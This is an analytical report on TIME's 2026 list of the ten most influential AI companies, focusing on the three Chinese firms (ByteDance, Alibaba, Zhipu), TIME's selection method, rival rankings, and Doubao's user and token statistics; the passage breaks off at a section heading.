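# TIME's ten most influential AI companies of 2026 and the three Chinese firms among them

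## The list TIME published and the ten companies on it

The American magazine TIME published *The 10 Most Influential AI Companies of 2026* on its website in late April 2026. Six of the companies are American (Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Meta and OpenAI), three are Chinese (Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu), and one, Mistral, is French. All ten make, sell or distribute AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, though for several this is a sideline to a much older business.

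### Publication

The exact publication date is slightly uncertain. The web address of TIME's page contains the date 27 April 2026, and a sister list, TIME's *The 10 Most Influential Hardware Companies of 2026* (2026), has the same date. TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, named all ten AI companies on 28 April, and Alibaba (2026) issued a statement that day. TIME's index page for the series shows 29 April, but that date probably marks an update, since the index also shows 6 May for an editor's letter that TIME's press office had quoted by 30 April.

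The AI list belongs to TIME100 Companies: Industry Leaders, a series TIME started in 2026. The series has 20 lists of ten companies, one list for each industry. Others cover finance, energy, education, and fashion and beauty, and the wellness list includes Sesame Workshop, the maker of the children's programme Sesame Street. Because the lists are divided by industry, Nvidia and Huawei, which both design AI chips, are on the hardware list instead of the AI list, even though TIME's heading for Nvidia was "AI's center of gravity".

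TIME also publishes an older and better-known list, the TIME100 Companies, which covers all industries and was in its sixth year. TIME (2026) announced it on 30 April, after taking nominations and polling its journalists and outside experts. Six of the ten AI companies are also on it: Alibaba, Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, ByteDance, Hugging Face and Zhipu are not, although TikTok, the video app that ByteDance created, is listed separately. Alibaba is therefore the only one of the three Chinese companies on both lists. Fung, writing for Alibaba's own news site, pointed out that the company had never before appeared on two TIME rankings in one year.

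Although the list has "100" in its name, *How We Chose the TIME100 Companies of 2026*, by TIME's editor in chief (Jacobs, 2026), gives a total of 205 companies in 20 sectors. *See which companies made Time's 2026 most influential list and why*, published in USA TODAY (Thompson, 2026), also gives 205. That total equals the 200 places on the industry lists plus the five winners of TIME's separate Impact Awards, assuming the industry lists include all of the TIME100 companies.

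In late August TIME (2026) published the TIME100 AI, its yearly list of influential people in the field, which has a similar name to the April list of companies but is separate from it. *《时代》2026年度AI百大人物*, an article from the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), reports that the heads of all three Chinese companies were on it, namely Liang Rubo of ByteDance, Wu Yongming of Alibaba and Zhang Peng of Zhipu. Wu was one of 17 people on the cover.

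### A list without ranks

TIME's list is almost certainly unranked, although Alibaba and the Hong Kong financial press both called it a "top 10". TIME did not number the entries on its hardware page, where Nvidia and Samsung come first and the other eight follow in alphabetical order. TechNode's list of the AI companies is also unnumbered, and it begins with ByteDance, Amazon and Zhipu, which is neither alphabetical order nor order of size. Alibaba's statement mentions no rank, though the company would have had every reason to mention a high one. The evidence supports saying that TIME included Zhipu among the ten, but not that it placed Zhipu above or below any other company.

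### The ten companies

The table lists the companies alphabetically. For Alphabet and Meta, which changed their names, the founding year is that of the original company.

| Company | Country | Founded | Main AI product | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | China | 1999 | Qwen, a family of models | It runs online marketplaces and rents out computing power. |
| Alphabet | United States | 1998, as Google | Gemini, a family of models and a chatbot | It owns Google and earns most of its money from advertising. |
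| Amazon | United States | 1994 | Bedrock, a service that rents out models from many makers | It sells goods online and runs a very large cloud computing business. |
| Anthropic | United States | 2021 | Claude, a family of models and a chatbot | It develops AI models and sells them mostly to businesses. |
| ByteDance | China | 2012 | Doubao, a chatbot | It runs video and news apps, among them Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. |
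| Hugging Face | United States | 2016 | The Hugging Face Hub, a website | It hosts models and data that developers share with one another. |
| Meta | United States | 2004, as Facebook | Muse, a family of models | It owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and lives on advertising. |
| Mistral | France | 2023 | The Mistral models | It develops models that customers can run on their own machines. |
| OpenAI | United States | 2015 | ChatGPT, a chatbot | It develops AI models and sells subscriptions and access to them. |
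| Zhipu | China | 2019 | GLM, a family of models | It develops AI models and sells access to them. |

Half of the ten are older companies that came to AI with money and customers from other businesses. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees in 2016 that Google would be an "AI-first company", and Jacobs recalls in the editor's letter that this seemed out of step with a business built on search and advertising. By Jacobs's figures, Gemini had gone from nearly 6% of the world's AI traffic at the start of 2025 to around a quarter, and Alphabet had reached a market value of $4 trillion. Google's *Alphabet is one of TIME's 100 most influential companies of 2026* (2026) quotes another TIME journalist, Andrew R. Chow, on the assets behind the recovery, including custom chips, a cloud business and YouTube. Alibaba and ByteDance are also in the older half, while Zhipu is in the other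 half and has no shop, video app or advertising business to pay for its models.

Hugging Face differs from the other nine because its influence rests mainly on other people's models. DW, the German broadcaster, describes it as a collaboration platform, and much of what is known about the popularity of Chinese models comes from its download counts. Mistral is the youngest of the ten. Fortune (2024) put it on a list of 50 AI innovators, along with OpenAI and Alibaba, in November 2024, when it was not yet two years old. In a post about the TIME lists, the company said it was proud that customers run its models "on their own terms, on their own infrastructure".

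### TIME's reasons for the three Chinese companies

This report takes TIME's reasons second-hand from a company statement and news reports. Alibaba quoted TIME's phrases about it in a statement on 28 April. AASTOCKS's *ByteDance, KNOWLEDGE ATLAS & BABA-W Join TIME's List* (2026) summarised the entries for all three companies (BABA-W is the Hong Kong exchange's short name for Alibaba). AASTOCKS is a stock-market news site and its English text is a machine translation, so its figures are more useful than its exact wording.

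TIME chose ByteDance for the size of Doubao's audience. The assistant had more than 155 million weekly active users, and more than 100 million daily ones during the Chinese New Year holiday in February, which made China one of the first countries where an AI assistant reached a mass market. An active user is someone who opens the product at least once in the given period. Fortune, in an article on ByteDance, gave Doubao 157 million monthly active users. If that figure were directly comparable with TIME's, nearly everyone who uses Doubao in a month would use it every week. The two figures more likely come from different dates or different methods of counting.

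TIME based its case for Alibaba on how many developers had adopted Qwen. According to AASTOCKS's summary, people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times and made over 200,000 derivative models. Alibaba's statement also quotes TIME as saying the company had become "a dominant force in open-source AI" in less than three years, and names Airbnb and Pinterest as users. Qwen is the world's most popular open-source model family in Alibaba's quotation, but one of the most popular in AASTOCKS's translation.

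Many of Alibaba's Qwen models are open-weight, meaning that anyone may download, run and modify their weights, the numbers set during training that largely make up a model. A company can run a downloaded Qwen model on its own computers without sending Alibaba any data. It can also create a derivative model by training the original a little further on its own documents, for instance to summarise reports. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports that more than 113,000 models had Qwen as their base by mid-2025, compared with 27,000 for Meta's Llama. TIME and Alibaba both say "open-source", but "open-weight" would be more exact, since open source in the strict sense also requires a maker to share the code and information about the training data. ByteDance, by contrast, has largely kept its models to itself and relied on the design of its apps to win users, as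 Fortune (2026) reported in April.

For Zhipu, TIME pointed to the quality of one model, GLM-5. AASTOCKS reports that GLM-5 had beaten Google's Gemini 3 Pro on certain benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and had come close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in programming and in tasks where a model works through many steps with software tools. The limit to certain benchmarks matters because a developer can usually find some test on which its model does well. In its summary of TIME's entry, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) gives Zhipu's progress in building advanced models on Chinese computing platforms as a further reason. CGTN was reporting on a foreign ministry briefing of 8 May, where the spokesperson Lin Jian, asked about the list, said that the frequent appearance of Chinese companies in international AI rankings reflected the country's technological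 advances.

Zhipu appears in the news under three names. "Zhipu", or "Zhipu AI", is the usual name in China and the one TechNode used for TIME's list. The company calls itself Z.ai abroad, and its shares trade in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, under the stock code 02513. AASTOCKS called it Knowledge Atlas in its report on the list and Zhipu in a related headline on the same page, giving that code both times. The company is based in Beijing. The Beijing government's *Beijing Leads in China's Top 50 AI Companies List* mentions its recently acquired nickname, "the world's first publicly listed LLM company". An LLM, or large language model, is an AI model that reads and writes text.

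### How the companies sell a model

A company that keeps a model's weights private can still sell the use of it, mainly through a public app or website, such as Doubao or ChatGPT, or through an API (application programming interface). An API is a paid connection that lets other software send requests to a model on its owner's servers. ByteDance sells API access to its models through Volcano Engine, its cloud platform. An online shop's software can, for example, send each customer's question to ByteDance's servers and show the customer the reply, without the shop holding a copy of the model. Makers of open-weight models also sell API access, because many customers would rather pay a small fee than run a large model themselves.

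They charge by the token. Tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model processes and generates, and most companies charge more for output than for input. In August Fortune (2026) reported Zhipu's prices for GLM-5.3-Flash, a newer model than the one TIME had praised, of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a customer who sends in a 20,000-token document and gets back a 1,000-token summary pays $0.0030 for the input and $0.0005 for the output, or about a third of a cent. Zhipu needs a huge number of such requests to earn much income.

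The price has to cover two kinds of computing. Training creates a model by adjusting its weights over a huge quantity of text and other data. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The same chips can often do both, but their makers increasingly advertise them for inference. According to TIME's entry on Nvidia, for example, the company said that its next system, Vera Rubin, would deliver five times the inference performance of its predecessor at a tenth of the cost per token. The entry adds that the largest technology companies also planned to use Vera Rubin to train new models.

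A company pays to train a model once, no matter how many people use it, but its inference bill rises with every question. TIME's figures for the three Chinese companies therefore have different financial implications. ByteDance pays for the computing behind every answer Doubao gives to the more than 100 million people who open it in a day, while Alibaba pays nothing when a developer downloads a Qwen model and runs it on their own computer. Alibaba also earns nothing from that use unless the developer rents its computers too.

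## How TIME chose the companies and what the choice measures

TIME's editors asked many people to suggest companies, then chose the ten by judgement. They published no scores, so an outsider cannot repeat the selection or find out which companies came close.

### The selection process

TIME's press release describes the 2026 selection process for the TIME100 Companies list in one sentence, which mentions nominations and a poll of journalists and outside experts. TIME (2025) gave a fuller account of the previous year's process. The editors, led by Emma Barker Bonomo, who also ran the 2026 edition, requested "suggestions and applications", so companies could nominate themselves. The editors then surveyed contributors and correspondents and sought advice from experts. They considered impact, innovation, ambition and success, and did not rely on any single data point or financial measure. They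 also wrote that influence comes in many forms, "for better and for worse", which implies that a place on the list is not an endorsement.

TIME (2024) described the method in almost the same words. Sesame Workshop, which is on the 2026 list, gives the same four factors for that year, so the method probably changed little.

The 2026 edition had a new theme, storytelling. In his letter, Jacobs wrote that the companies share an ability to tell a story that makes others want to follow. One of his examples is Rhode, a skincare brand whose founder, Hailey Bieber, built a YouTube channel before she had anything to sell. It is unclear whether the editors looked for good storytellers or only noticed the pattern afterwards. If they looked for storytellers, companies that seldom talk to the press were at a disadvantage.

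TIME probably chose the ten AI companies in much the same way, but this is an inference. In its introduction to the hardware list, TIME calls the industry lists "an expansion" of the TIME100 Companies issue. Jacobs also treats all the lists as one project. He names Amazon, Fishwife and N8iv Beauty among "the companies on this list", and none of them is on the TIME100 Companies list, so he must have had the industry lists in mind too. But TIME doesn't mention nominations, a poll or experts in the hardware introduction, and promises only a look at "the companies shaping their industries". Sesame Workshop, which is also on the wellness list, describes the polling only in connection with the TIME100 Companies list.

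TechNode's *ByteDance, Zhipu AI, and Alibaba named to TIME's top 10* (2026) describes the AI list as measuring broader impact on technology, industry and society, in contrast to rankings of model performance. This describes the result fairly, but TIME's general accounts of its method do not include this criterion for AI companies.

TIME's accounts do not include the number of nominations, the identities of the experts, the weight of each of the four factors or the editors' definition of influence, so a reader cannot check the result. TIME provides more detail for some of its other rankings. Its index page, *Companies*, shows separate methodology articles for the World's Most Impactful Companies, the World's Growth Leaders and several others from 2026.

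The AI list shows only that TIME's editors considered each company one of the ten most influential in AI in the spring of 2026, not that it beat a particular rival on any measure. The facts behind an entry, such as the 155 million weekly users that TIME gave for Doubao, are usually better evidence than a place on the list, because readers can check them against other sources.

### Overlap with the TIME100 Companies list

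Six of the ten AI companies are also on the TIME100 Companies list, as are six of the ten hardware companies (Boston Dynamics, Dell, Fujifilm, Huawei, Nvidia and Qualcomm). The 200 industry places and five Impact Awards add up to TIME's total of 205 companies only if no company fills two places, which suggests that TIME gave each company only one industry. TIME (2025) used a similar count the year before, when its "105 businesses" were the hundred on the list and five award winners.

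If TIME assigns each company to only one industry, Nvidia and Huawei would be left off the AI list because they count as hardware companies. Tencent, the Chinese games and messaging company, and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, are harder to place. Both are among the TIME100 Companies, but neither is on the AI list or the hardware list. If the arithmetic above is right, each is on one of the other 18 lists. TIME still seems to see a connection between SpaceX and AI, because its August list of people in AI includes Musk as SpaceX's chief executive.

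TIME called the hundred companies on its TIME100 Companies list a "diverse group", and a group chosen partly for variety will leave out some very large companies. Amazon and Microsoft are missing, while Jellycat, which makes soft toys, and Letterboxd, a film review website, are there. It is therefore doubtful that this list is harder to get onto than the list of ten AI companies, or that ByteDance, Zhipu, Amazon and Hugging Face missed it because they fell short.

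TikTok is on the list in place of ByteDance, among the companies that TIME calls "Disrupters", as Thompson reported. The editors may have thought one entry was enough for both, but they did not apply this as a general rule, since the list includes both Alibaba and Ant Group, a payments company in which Alibaba holds a large stake.

A company that drops off the list has not necessarily lost influence, because few companies stay on from one year to the next. Only 13 appear on both the 2025 and 2026 lists, even counting the appliance maker SharkNinja, which returned under the name of its beauty business. In 2024 TIME reported that just seven companies had stayed on from 2023. AI companies stayed on more often than average. Six of the ten on the AI list were among the TIME100 Companies in 2025, and four of those (Alibaba, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI) kept their places in 2026, while Amazon and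 ByteDance lost theirs.

### The companies TIME left out

Microsoft is not on the AI list because it is on TIME's software list, along with Adobe, Palantir and two security companies, according to Georgia Tech's *GT Computing's Entrepreneurial Ecosystem Fuels Rise of Two Influential Software Leaders* (2026).

The absence of DeepSeek and Moonshot, two Chinese developers of AI models, is harder to explain. Neither is on the AI list, the hardware list or the TIME100 Companies list for 2026. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. According to eHangzhou's *Hangzhou tech company CEOs make TIME100 AI list* (2025), R1 challenged OpenAI's newest model, and news of its reported training cost of $6 million led investors to sell Nvidia shares. TIME put DeepSeek on its 2025 list of companies, and a later web edition of that list (TIME, 2026) still labels the company "An AI 'Sputnik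 moment'".

Several explanations are possible:

- **Another industry.** Either company could in principle be on the software list, but this is unlikely, since both do the same kind of work as Zhipu, which TIME counted as an AI company.
- **Politics.** TIME did not avoid Chinese companies that are in trouble with Washington. Its hardware list includes Huawei and the drone maker DJI, whose new models American regulators had effectively blocked in December, and TIME even calls DJI a "geopolitical target".
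- **Size.** Zhipu is a small company, so a minimum size cannot explain why Moonshot is missing.
- **Turnover.** Most companies on the 2025 list disappeared in 2026, and DeepSeek's best-known success was by then more than a year old. This may well explain DeepSeek's absence, but Moonshot was not on the 2025 list either.
- **Applications.** TIME accepted applications in 2025 and nominations in 2026. If DeepSeek and Moonshot did not put themselves forward, the editors may have heard less about them. TIME does not publish the names it received, so nobody outside can test this.

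The editors may also have had more than ten good candidates for the ten places. None of the evidence suggests that TIME judged DeepSeek or Moonshot unimportant.

The August list of people makes that conclusion even less likely, at least for Moonshot. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2026* (2026) includes Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, four months after TIME left his company off the AI list. According to the commentary site The State of AI (2026), Jacobs wrote in the letter accompanying the August list that Moonshot's models sometimes beat the strongest American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was on the 2025 list of people but is not among the leaders or innovators of 2026, the two sections where TIME put most heads of companies. The table shows how six Chinese companies fared in TIME's lists.

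| Company | TIME100 Companies 2025 | TIME100 Companies 2026 | Industry list, April 2026 | People in AI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Yes | Yes | AI | Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming) |
| ByteDance | Yes | No, but TikTok is | AI | Liang Rubo |
| DeepSeek | Yes | No | Neither AI nor hardware | Not among leaders or innovators |
| Huawei | Yes | Yes | Hardware | He Tingbo |
| Moonshot | No | No | Neither AI nor hardware | Yang Zhilin |
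| Zhipu | No | No | AI | Zhang Peng |

Only Alibaba and Huawei appear in every column. Zhipu was on neither of the general company lists, so its place on the AI list was something of a breakthrough. The August list suggests that TIME stayed interested in the company at least through the summer.

TIME clearly chose some Chinese companies in 2025 partly for their AI models, since it labelled Alibaba a "Chinese AI competitor" and also mentioned AI in its label for DeepSeek. The 2025 list also included ByteDance, Huawei and companies from other industries, namely the carmaker BYD, the robot maker Unitree, the drinks chain Mixue and Pop Mart, which sells Labubu dolls. The August 2026 list names a hundred people, so it has more room for suppliers and newcomers than the April list of ten companies. Its Chinese business figures come from a wider range of AI companies than the three on the April list.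 They include Xiao Hong of Manus, which makes AI agents, Deng Taihua of the robot maker AgiBot, and Liang Mong Song, who helps run the chip manufacturer SMIC.

The August list also has puzzling omissions, such as Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which TIME had called the centre of gravity of AI in April. Webull (2026), an investors' news feed, called Huang's absence a miss and suggested that TIME probably tries to include new faces each year. TIME acknowledged that opinion played a part in this list. Its stated aim, quoted by Webull, was to find people who represent the year's main storylines and who "in our opinion" have the most influence on them.

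### Lists with explicit rules

Other publishers use stricter entry rules and get very different results. The Hurun Report, best known for its lists of rich people, ranked China's top 50 AI companies by value in January 2026. It valued listed companies at their closing share price on 9 January, and unlisted ones by comparison with similar companies or by their latest round of investment. Seven of the top ten were AI chipmakers, including the top three (Cambricon, Moore Threads and MetaX), according to Xinhua's *China's AI chip firms lead 2025 top 50 ranking*. Hurun's chairman, Rupert Hoogewerf, partly credited American export controls, which had sped up China's efforts to make its own chips.

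Hurun left out ByteDance because AI is not its main business, and DeepSeek because it concentrates on basic research. It included Moonshot, which TIME did not choose, as one of the three youngest companies on its list. Alibaba earns most of its money from other businesses, so the rule that excluded ByteDance would presumably exclude it too. Of TIME's three Chinese choices, only Zhipu clearly fits Hurun's rule. The rule suits an investor who wants to know how the stock market values specialised AI companies, but it excludes the maker of an AI assistant with more than 100 million daily users on some days.

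Forbes admits only private companies to its AI 50 (Forbes, 2026). That rules out Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, as well as Alibaba and Zhipu, which are both listed in Hong Kong. At most five of TIME's ten could have been on the Forbes list.

The business magazine Fast Company's ranking of innovative companies includes an AI category with 20 places. Alibaba (2026) announced in March that it had come sixth and was the only Asian company in the category. Applicants must pay a fee that depends on company size and application date, and Fast Company does not refund unsuccessful applicants. Its *What Are the Application Deadlines and Rates?* defends the fee as a contribution to the cost of a very large editorial project. ByteDance and Zhipu may be absent simply because they did not apply.

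| List | Main rule | ByteDance | Alibaba | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME's AI list | Editors' judgement | On the list | On the list | On the list |
| Hurun China AI Top 50 | Company value, with AI as the main business | Excluded | Probably excluded | Meets the rule |
| Forbes AI 50 | Private companies only | Meets the rule | Excluded | Excluded |
| Fast Company, AI category | Editorial selection, with a fee for applicants | Not on the list | Sixth | Not on the list |

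ByteDance also placed differently on two of TIME's own lists in 2025. It was one of the hundred most influential companies that year, but TrueUp's *ByteDance Rankings and Awards*, a third-party compilation, lists it as 534th among TIME's World's Best Companies. Both results can be right, since a company can have enormous influence without being a good employer or having a good reputation. The same compilation lists ByteDance's reputation as "Poor" in a 2025 Axios Harris poll.

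### How companies and officials used the list

Alibaba used TIME's recognition to promote itself. Its announcement of 28 April placed the company alongside "AI pioneers such as OpenAI, Alphabet, and Anthropic" and advertised two new products, the video generator HappyHorse 1.0 and HappyOyster, a model that simulates virtual worlds. A few days later, *Alibaba Clinches Back-to-Back Spot on TIME100 Most Influential Companies List* (Fung, 2026) noted that TIME had put Alibaba among the "Titans", a category that also contains Google, Netflix and Boeing. The year before, Alibaba had been in the "Innovators" category. When TIME chose Alibaba's chief executive for the August list, Alibaba (2026) counted this as its third honour from the magazine that year and promoted its cloud revenue in the same statement.

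The claim about Qwen changed. In April Alibaba quoted TIME as calling Qwen the "most popular" family of open-source models. Fung wrote that it was the "most widely adopted", and by August Alibaba was calling it the "most-downloaded". Of these three claims, only the last refers to something a website can count directly, and a download does not show that anyone went on to use the model.

American companies and institutions did much the same. Google published an excerpt from TIME's article about the company on the day the TIME100 Companies list came out, and Georgia Tech celebrated two software companies that its staff and graduates had founded.

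The Chinese government also used the list. On 8 May a Shenzhen TV reporter told foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian that people saw China's three places as strong proof of its progress, and asked for a response. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on May 8, 2026* (2026), Lin replied that many rankings had recognised Chinese AI products. He attributed China's strength in large-scale use, open-source models and the full range of AI technology to its "pursuit of self-reliant innovation". He warned that "those who try to fence out others" would only isolate themselves, and invited more foreign companies to try the Chinese market.

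Lin did not name the United States, but the warning fits China's usual complaints about American export controls. CGTN (2026) left out the warning and kept the friendlier invitation. It also added TIME's reasons, which Lin had not mentioned, for choosing the three companies. Of those reasons, only Zhipu's work with Chinese computing platforms has much to do with self-reliance. Doubao's audience and Qwen's popularity show that the two products succeeded, but not that self-reliance was the cause.

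TIME benefits from the attention too. The State of AI reports that the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte was the main sponsor of the August list, with Booking.com and the technology services company Cognizant as partners. The heads of Deloitte's consulting business, Booking.com's parent company and Cognizant were due to speak at a TIME dinner in San Francisco on 14 September, alongside people from the list. TIME had already held AI events that year in Davos, Cannes, New York and San Francisco, and planned a forum in Washington for 2027. The State of AI found no sign that sponsors influenced the selection and did not suggest that they had. The concern is that a magazine that earns money by bringing the AI industry together has a reason to keep the industry's leaders interested in its lists.

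These sponsorship details concern the August list, so they do not show who, if anyone, sponsored the AI list in April. TIME later ran labelled advertising for Ally, an online bank, on its index page for the company lists, but this ordinary advertising has no obvious connection with the choice of AI companies.

### Editorial lists as evidence

The best argument for a list like TIME's is that no formula captures every kind of influence. Hurun's rule excludes ByteDance, and Forbes's excludes Alibaba, for reasons unrelated to how many people use their AI. Editors can include both, and can add a small company such as Zhipu if its models seem important enough. They can also draw on reporting. The State of AI criticizes other aspects of the August list but praises the interviews and business figures in its entries, and counts 17 reporters who worked on it.

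Editorial lists also record what a large news organisation thought at the time, which can be useful years later. TIME (2023) said that achievements in AI had earned places for more than a dozen of that year's hundred companies, up from five in 2022. The State of AI reports that the leaders on TIME's list in 2023 were mostly academics and founders of AI laboratories, whereas in 2026 many ran companies that make chips or own data centers. Changes of this size reflect changes in the industry as well as the editors' views.

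TIME calls people and companies "influential" for very different reasons, which is a serious weakness of its lists. The State of AI points out that the August list includes both SMIC's Liang Mong Song, whose decisions limit what chips China can make, and the celebrity Paris Hilton, whose remarks about AI reach a huge audience. The April list has a milder form of the same problem. According to AASTOCKS (2026), TIME cited ByteDance's audience and Zhipu's test results, which have no common scale.

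Editors who ask established people for names will also tend to hear about companies that are already well known. Fortune's November 2024 list of 50 AI innovators included at least eight Chinese companies, among them Baidu, MiniMax and Moonshot, but not DeepSeek. Two months later DeepSeek released R1 and drew worldwide attention. A formula based on company value might well have missed DeepSeek too, which is a good reason not to treat any such list as a forecast.

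Ten companies are too few to support any claim about China's share of influence in AI. Three of the ten are Chinese, but the share would have fallen from 30% to 10% if TIME had classed Nvidia and Microsoft as AI companies and dropped two of the Chinese ones to make room. It would have risen to 50% if TIME had chosen DeepSeek and Moonshot over Mistral and Hugging Face. On the AI and hardware lists together, five of the 20 companies are Chinese. On the TIME100 Companies list, about six in a hundred are, or seven if TikTok is counted.

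## ByteDance and its chatbot's mass audience in China

ByteDance made TIME's list because of the size of its audience. Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo started the company with Toutiao, a news app, and later added Douyin and TikTok. ByteDance released the Doubao chatbot in August 2023, ten months after ChatGPT (Gordon, 2025, *China’s ByteDance could be forced to sell TikTok U.S*). It uses the name Doubao for both the chatbot and the family of models behind it, so a figure for "Doubao" can refer to either.

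### From video app to chatbot to cloud

Douyin had 1.029 billion users in September 2026, when China had 1.281 billion monthly mobile internet users. Both figures come from QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that measures app use, as reported in 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声* (2026). ByteDance can therefore use Douyin to put Doubao in front of most Chinese smartphone users without buying advertising from anyone else. Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba spent more on advertising their AI apps in 2025, yet Doubao had more users and retained them better. In August, TIME's *Liang Rubo* (2026), a profile of ByteDance's chief executive, partly credited Doubao's success to its integration with Douyin.

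A huge audience does not guarantee a leading chatbot, though. Tencent's WeChat has 1.154 billion monthly users, more than Douyin, but Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao, did not make the top three AI apps in QuestMobile's ranking for the first half of 2026. The top three were Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen app and DeepSeek, according to 三言财经's *机构：豆包上半年月活超3.8亿，跻身全网APP前16* (2026).

To keep people coming back, ByteDance also adjusts the product to the way they use it. Caixin describes a "product-first" approach, in which ByteDance designs an app before the models are good enough for it and expects them to catch up. It then added voice, video and support for Chinese dialects to Doubao. Its priorities later changed. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) relays a report that ByteDance was halving a team of about 50 people who planned and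 evaluated the chat product, and moving some of them to jobs in monetisation or at Feishu, its office app. This is decent evidence that use shapes the app, but much weaker evidence that users' conversations improve the underlying models.

Businesses pay to use the same models through Volcano Engine. By June, more than 200 companies had each used over a trillion tokens there in a year, twice as many companies as at the end of 2025, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of the tokens that models processed on China's public clouds in 2025, more than any competitor. The chatbot and the cloud are separate businesses. When reporters asked Volcano Engine's president, Tan Dai, about plans to charge for Doubao, he said the chatbot was not his responsibility, according to DoNews' *深夜哄你开心的豆包，也要“向钱看齐”了* (2026).

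### Doubao's users, by day, week and month

TIME gave weekly and daily user counts for Doubao, but neither can be used as a monthly count, because the gap between these measures depends on how often people return. Suppose 30 people each open an app once in a 30-day month, all on different days. The app has 30 monthly users, but seven in any week and one on any day. If the same people opened it every day, all three counts would be 30.

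*字节开始跟你算账了* (虎嗅, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives QuestMobile's monthly count for March, and *豆包收费背后* (路, 2026) gives its count for June. The Chinese business news outlet LatePost reported more than 200 million daily users in the first half of the year, and *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (凤凰网科技, 2026) repeats that figure.

| Date | Users | Counted over | Who counted | Reported by |
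|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published December 2025 | 157 million | A month | Not stated | Gordon |
| December 2025 | 227 million | A month | Not stated | Caixin |
| February 2026 | Over 100 million | A day | Not stated | AASTOCKS, from TIME |
| Published April 2026 | Over 155 million | A week | Not stated | AASTOCKS, from TIME |
| March 2026 | 345 million | A month | QuestMobile | 虎嗅 |
| First half of 2026 | Over 200 million | A day | LatePost's reporting | 凤凰网科技 |
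| June 2026 | 382 million | A month | QuestMobile | 路 |
| September 2026 | 419 million | Probably a month | QuestMobile | 观点新媒体 |

TIME's figures are credible but were already out of date when the list came out. The weekly count is about two thirds of Caixin's monthly count for December, a plausible ratio, but less than half of QuestMobile's for March, so it probably dates from around the turn of the year. The daily count was also a low estimate. Caixin reports that Doubao had already passed 100 million daily users at its 2025 peak, and JPMorgan called this a milestone in a note of 30 January, more than two weeks before the holiday.

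Lunar New Year was also an unusual time to measure an audience, because ByteDance had paid 1 billion yuan to be the exclusive AI cloud partner of the Spring Festival Gala, the state television show that much of China watches on New Year's Eve. The company also gave away more than 10,000 gadgets during the broadcast.

Gordon's count of 157 million monthly users is even older, which probably explains why it is so close to TIME's weekly count. QuestMobile's June 2026 figure was 172.1% higher than a year earlier, so Doubao had about 140 million monthly users in June 2025. Gordon's figure falls between that and December's 227 million.

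Doubao's 227 million users in December is a monthly figure, while the 200 million for the following spring is daily, so comparing them would wrongly suggest that Doubao had lost users. Its monthly audience grew by about two thirds between December and June, if Caixin's source and QuestMobile count users the same way. QuestMobile says its September figure of 419 million counts each person once, but that figure may cover more than the standalone app.

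In September the average Doubao user opened the app 72 times and spent 132.5 minutes in it, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026). That is less than two minutes a visit, and about 1% of the 190 hours that the average Chinese user spent on the mobile internet that month. DeepSeek's users opened its app slightly less often but spent slightly more total time in it. Yuanbao's users opened theirs about half as often as Doubao's users did, and Qwen's users opened theirs fewer than 20 times.

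Average time per Doubao user had fallen 7.8% since June, but the audience had grown over the same months, so total time spent was roughly flat. Casual new users may have pulled the average down.

### Tokens per day

ByteDance prefers to publicise how many tokens its models process a day. The first and last figures below come from 李 (2026), *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro*, the two for 2025 come from Gordon, and the one for March 2026 comes from *豆包大模型*, a DoNews page of news summaries.

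| Date | Tokens per day |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | 120 billion |
| March 2025 | 12.7 trillion |
| September 2025 | Over 30 trillion |
| March 2026 | Over 100 trillion |
| June 2026 | Over 180 trillion |

The token count covers ByteDance's own apps as well as its business customers, so it is a fair guide to how much work the models do, but not to how many people chat with Doubao. Most of the tokens must come from elsewhere, because if 200 million daily users accounted for all 180 trillion, each would use 900,000 a day, the length of several long novels.

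Video is probably a large part of the answer. In March ByteDance priced its video model, Seedance 2.0, at 46 yuan per million tokens, or roughly 1 yuan per second of video, according to DoNews. A second of video therefore uses about 22,000 tokens, slightly more than reading and summarizing a 20,000-token document. 澎湃新闻's *财晓得丨豆包正式开始收费，AI公司都是怎么变现的？* (2026) attributes 55% of token use to short dramas, which are series of very brief episodes watched on phones, but it is unclear whether this means 55% of ByteDance's tokens or of some wider total. AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, also raise the count. A rising token count may mean more users, longer tasks or more video, and these bring in very different amounts of money.

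Comparisons with national totals are risky too. Gordon (2026), in *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze*, reported that China's data regulator put the country's use at 140 trillion tokens a day in March. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) gives more than 500 trillion for June. On those figures, ByteDance's share would have fallen from about 70% to 36% in three months, while its own use nearly doubled. It seems more likely that the two totals include different things.

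Public cloud figures suggest that ByteDance itself accounts for most of the use of its models. Volcano Engine handled 49.5% of the 1,944 trillion tokens processed on public clouds in 2025, or about 2.6 trillion a day. ByteDance's models were handling 12.7 trillion a day in March of that year and 30 trillion by September. Unless the two counts define a token call very differently, outside customers made up perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the total.

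### The cost of free users

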